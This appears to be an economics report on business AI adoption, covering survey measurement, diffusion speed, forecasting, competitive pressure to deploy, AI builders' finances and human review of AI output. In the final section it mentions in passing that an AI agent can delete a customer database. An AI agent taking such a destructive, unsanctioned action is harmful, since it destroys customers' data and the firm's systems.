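At the end of 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI. Allen takes these figures from three surveys, and all three could be right. Suppose 50 of the example firm's 1,000 staff use a chatbot to draft emails. A survey of firms counts it once, the same as a bakery with two employees that uses AI. An employment-weighted survey counts all 1,000 staff, and a survey of workers counts 50. If the survey asks about AI "in producing goods or services", the firm may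 not be counted at all.

Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs, and they use AI most. Allen considers such differences in samples and units the main reason the estimates diverge. However, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, shows that weighting the 18% estimate by employment raises it to only 32%. Weighting therefore explains 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Much of the rest probably comes from how the researchers asked the question and whom they asked.

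Reported adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. In September 2025, 10% of firms said they used AI in producing goods or services. In November the Census Bureau asked about "any business function" instead, and 17.3% said yes. The reported rate in manufacturing rose by 159%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that the European Union's survey lists eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question with a few examples. The executives behind the 78% also chose from a list, which included robotics and image processing. A manager who doesn't think of invoice scanning as AI might answer no to a general question but yes to a list.

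Survey estimates of adoption also depend on who answers. About a tenth of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey don't know whether their firm uses AI, and senior executives may feel pressure to say that it does.

Such details can produce false trends. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo Global Management appeared to show AI use falling at large companies. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, and the survey wording did not change in that period. An executive order has since required the Census Bureau to call AI "Super Intelligence" in its questions. The overall rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and rose to 25.0% in the next, so any effect seems small.

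None of these counts measures how much firms use AI. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% used it every day. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. If the share of firms using AI rises from 69% to 75% and the new users use it as much as the existing ones, total use grows by 9%. British executives increased their own use by about 50% in less than a year, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Where most firms already use some AI, a forecast of how many will adopt it leaves out most of the possible growth in use.

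### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They expect people, organisations and institutions to change slowly even if AI's capabilities improve quickly. The San Francisco Fed (2026) compares AI with electrification and considers a similarly long wait possible.

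Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI runs on equipment people already own and takes no specialised training, which supports the case for faster diffusion. They cite a poll in which the share of American employees using AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years. In Goldschlag's figures, computer use at work rose from 24.6% to 49.8% between 1984 and 1997. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the speed b is 0.49 a year for AI and 0.09 for computers, so AI spread more than five times as fast. The speed for American firms' use of AI in 2026 is almost the same, at 0.51.

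This comparison makes AI adoption look faster than it is, for two reasons. Employers paid thousands of dollars for a computer and expected staff to use it, whereas trying a chatbot costs almost nothing. Only 8% of American workers used AI daily in mid-2025. The choice of starting date also matters, because AI spread very slowly until generative tools arrived. The Census Bureau found that 3.2% of businesses used AI in 2018 and 3.8% in late 2023.

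The two sides partly measure different things, since first use of AI can spread in months, while reorganising work takes years. Anthropic sells AI and has a reason to stress speed, but Appel and colleagues also report that complex uses depend on giving AI the right information. For some firms, that means modernising their data and reorganising, even if they rent the AI.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI can make its own introduction cheaper. Agents that search a firm's files and connect its systems might reduce the roll-out cost, but they can't settle who should do which job afterwards. The number of business functions in which firms use AI would be a useful test. The slow view will look wrong if that number grows as fast as the number of firms using AI, and right if half of firms use AI in 2029 but most still confine it to three functions.

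### Rules for forecasters

A forecaster should predict capability, use, intensity and payoff separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates what AI can do, where organisations deploy it, and how society changes. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording can move such dates by 10 to 15 years, far less than the 69 years between these two.

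Multiplying the parts shows which one a payoff forecast depends on. Suppose 41% of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours, save 30% of the time in those hours, and half of the saving becomes extra output:

0.41 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.6%

To reach the 1.4% that executives expect, 93% of workers would have to use AI at this intensity, or the same workers would have to use it for about nine hours a week instead of four. The second seems more plausible, so a forecaster who expects 1.4% should predict hours of use.

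Past errors also differ for each part, so one discount for optimism won't correct them all:

| What to forecast | A question that can be checked | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can an agent finish a given task unaided? | Experts have moved their dates earlier |
| Use | What share of firms used AI in the past two weeks? | Too high in 2023, accurate in December 2025, too low in spring 2026 |
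| Intensity | What share of workers use AI every day? | Nobody seems to have scored a forecast |
| Payoff | How much more did output per worker grow than at similar firms without AI? | Three-year forecasts not yet due |

Anyone who fits an S-curve should publish results for several ceilings. Forecasters of AI use should also estimate how many firms will stop using it, since the total can stay stable while individual firms start and stop.

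Finally, the survey question has to stay the same until the forecast falls due. The Census Bureau broadened its wording in November 2025, which left about six months of earlier forecasts with no comparable outcome. The Bureau could have checked those forecasts by asking part of the sample the old question for another six months.

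## Why firms keep deploying when returns fall short

AI spread faster in 2026 than firms had expected in the spring, and most firms plan to spend more on it, although many of their projects have yet to pay off. Firms keep investing partly because they are willing to wait for gains that may arrive late. A firm can also have good reason to buy AI that will never raise its profits, and some of the pressure on managers has little to do with returns.

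### Bigger budgets, closer scrutiny

The advisory firm Teneo surveyed more than 350 chief executives of listed companies in October and November 2025, and 68% planned to spend more on AI in 2026 (Mousicos, 2025, *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns*). But Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success* reports that only 44% of AI projects for internal uses, 40% for administration and 39% for dealing with customers had a tangible return. Some of the other projects had probably only just started, so these figures don't imply that most projects had failed.

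Gartner's surveys also found that most firms planned to spend more. In February, Gartner (2026) reported that 75% of CFOs planned to raise technology budgets for 2026, and 48% planned rises of at least 10%. In October, TechSpot reported that 85% of companies planned to spend more on AI the following year, although almost four in ten were already over budget.

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. They said only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return. Asked about technology in general, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the value. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so many were investing in a way they did not recommend. IBM sells AI and consulting, so it benefits when firms fear falling behind.

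Scrutiny of these budgets grew during 2026. Many AI vendors charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word, and in the spring some technology companies had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. By July, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) described a backlash as costs rose without a similar rise in productivity. In October, *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, 2026) reported a figure from Cloudera, a data-management company, that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans that year because of token costs. A redesign may mean only a switch to a cheaper model.

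Firms showed further signs of caution in November. PYMNTS (2026) reported that Apple had capped its AI spending. PYMNTS's *Companies Put Investment Returns Ahead of Demand in Spending Plans* (2026) found that returns on past investments had become a stronger trigger for new corporate spending than a recovery in customer demand.

A firm's AI budget can grow while its spending falls. For example, a firm that budgeted $1 million for AI this year but spent $1.4 million might set next year's budget at $1.2 million. Its budget would rise by 20%, but its spending would fall by 14% if it kept to the new limit. Surveys of budget plans also count firms, not dollars, so a firm that adds 1% counts as much as one that doubles its spending.

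### A game that both firms lose

Competition can make spending on AI sensible for each firm and wasteful for all of them. Take two firms that sell to the same customers. Deploying AI costs a firm $3 million a year and creates $1 million of new value. It also takes $4 million of profit from the rival if the rival has not deployed. The table gives one firm's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars:

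| | Rival abstains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm abstains | 0 | −4 |
| Firm deploys | 1 + 4 − 3 = +2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The firm is better off deploying whether its rival abstains (+2 against 0) or deploys (−2 against −4). The rival faces the same choice, so both deploy and each loses $2 million a year, though neither would lose anything if both abstained.

More generally, let v be the new value, s the profit taken from a rival without AI, and c the cost. Deploying beats abstaining by v + s − c, whatever the rival does. Two firms that both deploy end up worse off than if neither had when v is less than c. Both conditions hold when

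v < c < v + s

Each firm would deploy even if AI created no new value, because $4 million of profit is at stake and deploying costs $3 million.

The game also explains how a firm can be disappointed with AI and still renew it. Its profits fall by $2 million, but without AI they would have fallen by $4 million. The firm could truthfully report in a survey that AI had not raised its profits and that it would increase its AI budget next year.

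In principle, two firms that compete year after year could both hold back from deploying. If each would respond to the other's deployment by deploying permanently, the first to deploy would gain $2 million in the first year and lose $2 million in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, the later losses are worth $20 million, ten times the gain. In practice, this restraint is hard to sustain because a firm often can't see whether its rival's staff use a chat assistant, new competitors can enter, and competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a technology.

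Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proves a related result for many firms. When productivity rises, each firm can either expand output or shorten its staff's hours. Under a stated condition, all of them expand, even though firms and workers would both be better off if none did. The model fixes the market's total revenue, so one firm can gain revenue only if another loses it. Because of this assumption, the model explains the mechanism clearly but isn't evidence that AI markets work this way.

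### Whether the gains come from rivals

The outcome of the game depends mainly on how much profit a firm takes from its rival by deploying AI. If that transfer were $1.5 million instead of $4 million, deploying would cost $3 million and bring in only $2.5 million, so neither firm would do it.

The most direct evidence comes from Acharya, Shao and Xu, who found that TFP rose by 8.87% at companies that adopted AI and fell by 0.7% at the others. In the game, 80% of a lone adopter's gain comes from its rival. For the same to hold for these companies, there would have to be about ten non-adopters of the same size for every adopter, so the real transfers may be much smaller than in the game. But a company that loses customers and cuts its workforce to match may show no fall in TFP, so the 0.7% could understate what non-adopters lost.

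Other findings are harder to interpret. The growth that Babina and colleagues linked to new products could have come from new spending or from customers taken from competitors. Federal Reserve economists found little effect of AI on national productivity, which could be because AI mostly moved sales between firms or because its gains were small.

The lost profit may also go to customers through lower prices, as Hitt and Brynjolfsson suggested for computers. If that happens with AI, both firms in the game could lose money while their customers gain more than the firms lose. An agreement between the firms not to deploy it would then be bad for everyone else.

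Managers decide whether to deploy AI based on how much they believe it will take from rivals, and they may be wrong. Suppose two firms both believe that AI takes $4 million from a rival when it really takes $1 million. Both deploy it, although each would be $1 million a year better off without it, whatever the other did. They may not discover the mistake, because neither sees what would have happened if it had not deployed AI.

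If competition drives deployment, researchers should find that firms deploy AI soon after their direct rivals do, that they deploy more often where customers can switch easily, and that monopolies are slower. Public bodies are a useful comparison because few have rivals. The British government gave 20,000 staff Microsoft's Copilot in a three-month trial, so competition is not the only reason to try AI, though a trial is a smaller commitment than a permanent roll-out.

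### Learning early and copying others

A firm may also accept poor returns now to learn where AI works. Suppose it runs ten pilots at $0.2 million each, and each has a 10% chance of finding a use worth $4 million. Together the pilots cost $2 million and bring in $4 million on average, although nine out of ten fail. The firm has about a 65% chance of finding at least one good use.

Investing to learn only works if the firm notices which pilots succeed, expands those and stops the others. In March, Gartner (2026) similarly urged CFOs to treat AI as a portfolio, and argued that value often appears first as better decisions and faster adaptation. A firm that invests to learn should therefore have many small projects, written rules for stopping them, and spending that shifts towards the successful ones.

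The evidence that firms keep deploying AI in order to learn is mixed. In an IBM report, *Chief AI Officers solving the ai roi puzzle* (2025), 68% of chief AI officers said they start projects even if they can't assess the impact. They may be exploring, but a firm learns little about returns from a project it can't assess. *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner also describes "rigid 12-month payback demands". A firm would not judge a project meant mainly for learning that way. Waiting also has option value, because later tools may be cheaper and skills learned on today's tools may soon be outdated.

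Firms may deploy AI because a rival's AI threatens their sales, or they may copy other firms because those firms seem to know something or because being seen as backward is embarrassing. IBM's question about falling behind can't separate these motives. A better test is whether firms follow admired companies in other industries, since those companies can't take their customers.

The rush to use more tokens looks like imitation. Landymore (2026) reports in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Both companies later dropped their leaderboards. A leaderboard rewards employees for using more AI, whether or not the work is useful, so it is hard to explain as a response to competition. The companies were not investing cautiously either, if one employee at a single business could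 spend more than $150,000 a month.

Status also seems to matter in marketing. In a Gartner (2026) survey published in May, 70% of chief marketing officers called becoming an AI leader a critical goal for the year, and 70% said their processes weren't mature enough to use AI at scale, so at least 40% must have said both. Menkhoff's German experiment is better evidence that information about other firms matters, since telling managers how many firms in their industry used AI raised their expectations of AI. But this effect could reflect sensible learning from other firms' experience as well as imitation.

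### Investors, boards and money already spent

Investors can push managers to spend on AI and to show results quickly. In Teneo's survey, 53% of investors expected new AI projects to bring returns within six months, as did 52% of chief executives at mid-sized companies but only 16% at the largest companies. Listed companies that hired AI specialists, however, took two to three years to start growing faster. Among board members, 77% expect AI to deliver value through productivity and cost savings, according to TechSpot.

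Managers under this pressure have a reason to choose projects whose savings are easy to announce. Gartner's *Autonomous Business and AI Layoffs May Create Budget Room* (2026) quotes analyst Helen Poitevin as saying that "many CEOs turn to layoffs to demonstrate quick AI returns". Gartner's survey of 350 executives found that about 80% of organisations piloting or using autonomous systems had cut staff, and that cuts were about as common where returns were high as where they were modest or negative. Layoffs therefore don't seem to improve returns, although the survey can't show how the same firms would have done without them.

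To test whether investor pressure drives AI spending, researchers could compare listed companies with similar private ones, whose managers don't answer to the stock market every quarter. If it does, listed companies should spend more, and their AI announcements should cluster around results days.

Managers may keep a failing project going to avoid admitting a mistake, even though money already spent shouldn't affect a decision about the future. It is hard to prove that this is why a firm continues, and continuing a disappointing project is often right. If the assistant at the example firm with 1,000 office staff turned out to be worth only $1 million a year, the project would lose about $1.1 million over five years. But once the firm had paid for the roll-out, it should still renew the licences, because they cost only $0.5 million a year.

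If firms were making a sunk-cost error, those that had spent more on the roll-out would be more likely to renew than others getting the same current benefit. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for AI. Many firms have abandoned projects or capped spending, which suggests that past spending doesn't stop most managers from cutting back. Sunk costs also wouldn't explain why firms start new projects.

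### Companies that build AI

A firm that uses AI can recover from a disappointing project by cancelling it. The companies that build AI models and data centres take more risk because they invest years ahead based on forecast demand. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital spending reaches about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. They conclude that investment has run ahead of revenue in some parts of the industry, and that some valuations depend on productivity gains that have not yet appeared in cash flows.

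If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years and its owners want a 10% return, it has to earn roughly $200 billion a year, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. That equals licences for 400 million employees at the example firm's price of $500 a year, or only 11 million employees each using $1,500 of tokens a month, the cap that Landymore says Uber imposed. Firms would need to spend less than this because consumers will pay part of the bill and data-centre buildings last longer than five years. Investment in later years will require further revenue.

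AI builders need customers to use AI heavily, not just sign up for it. Gartner forecasts that spending on AI agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.5 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027. If customers respond to poor returns by capping their token use, adoption surveys will still count them as users, but the builders' revenue will fall short of forecast.

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026, and a simple valuation formula shows how customers' disappointment could cause such a fall. If profits grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, a company is worth

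value = next year's profit / (r − g)

A company that expects a profit of $5 billion next year is worth $125 billion if the discount rate is 10% and investors expect profits to grow 6% a year. If they lower their growth forecast to 5%, its value drops by a fifth, to $100 billion, although next year's expected profit hasn't changed.

But the same 20% fall would follow if investors still expected growth of 6% and required a return of 11%. *CFOs face a tough choice on AI spending as borrowing costs rise* (Estrada, 2026) reports that borrowing costs were rising in November, so customers' poor returns may not have caused the fall in shares. Disappointment with AI also fits the timing, since companies had begun to cap their token spending by June. A comparison with other fast-growing companies would help separate the two explanations, because higher borrowing costs should hurt their shares too,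 whereas disappointment with AI should not.

A lower share price makes it more expensive for builders to raise money, so they may build less or charge more. Landymore argues that vendors are subsidising tokens to win customers, so prices may never be lower than they are now. Higher prices would reduce users' returns, but in the two-firm game the cost of deploying would have to rise from $3 million to more than $5 million before either firm stopped.

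Some builders carry more risk than others. NVIDIA earned $75.2 billion from data centres in a single quarter, and it keeps that money even if its customers overestimated demand, though its future orders would suffer. Wang and Chen, writing in May, before the fall, saw the greatest weakness in private AI model companies, speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits.

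### What disappointment does to safeguards

Poor returns could make AI use safer if firms respond by using less of it. There is fairly direct evidence of cutbacks, since Uber has a spending cap, Amazon and Meta have stopped ranking staff by how much they use AI, and most of the organisations in Cloudera's survey changed their plans. But most of the named examples are technology companies that had used AI unusually heavily. Spending caps also aren't designed to reduce risk. They may push staff towards cheaper, less reliable models, and an AI agent that uses very few tokens can still delete a customer database.

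Firms could instead try to recover their outlay by checking AI's work less. Under moderate assumptions, the example firm's assistant was worth $1.2 million a year, after allowing each user 24 minutes a week for checking. If staff stopped checking, the benefit would rise to $1.5 million a year, and the project would go from losing $0.3 million over five years to making about $0.8 million. The saving is immediate, but the cost of an undetected error may not appear for years. If dropping the checks added a 5% chance each year of an error costing $10 million, the average cost would be $0.5 million a year, more than the $0.3 million saved. Yet 77% of firms that took the risk would see no such error in five years.

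Much of the evidence shows a motive for this, but little shows firms doing it. Gibson reports that 54% of the 150 finance executives Gartner surveyed in August 2026 planned to fund higher AI spending partly by cutting staff and costs in sales and administration. These departments often include the legal, finance and compliance staff who check other people's work. Gartner warns that cutting staff before AI systems are ready can lead to lost knowledge and bottlenecks, but the survey did not ask who reviews AI output. Among British and Irish chief executives in IBM's *2025 CEO study*, 66% felt they must take more risks than rivals to stay ahead, and 64% thought the productivity gains from automation were worth significant risk.

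Pressure doesn't always lead to job cuts, however. In a Gartner survey of 321 customer-service leaders, 80% felt pressure to change their workforce because of AI, but only 31% had made or planned frontline layoffs. In Denmark, about a third of the new tasks that AI had created by 2024 involved reviewing its output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

Firms also need to be able to stop an AI system quickly. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) found that most organisations would need at least several working days to halt AI spending that went over budget. Some may have a faster way to shut down a system for safety reasons, but others may be just as slow to stop a harmful agent.

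The two-firm game suggests that learning AI creates little new value wouldn't change either firm's decision to deploy, but learning that rivals gain few customers from it would. Dasdan argues that companies developing advanced AI face a similar game when certain payoff conditions hold, and judges cooperation among them harder than past arms control on most of eight criteria. This judgement is qualitative and doesn't show how much a fall in expected revenue would change the companies' spending on safety.

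Researchers could measure how poor returns affect safeguards by asking the same firms each year whether their AI projects met forecasts and what share of AI output a person checks before anyone acts on it. If that share fell fastest at firms whose projects fell short, poor returns would probably be weakening safeguards. The survey should also record total AI use, because a firm that checks 50% of 1,000 outputs leaves 500 unchecked, while one that checks 40% of 500 leaves 300.
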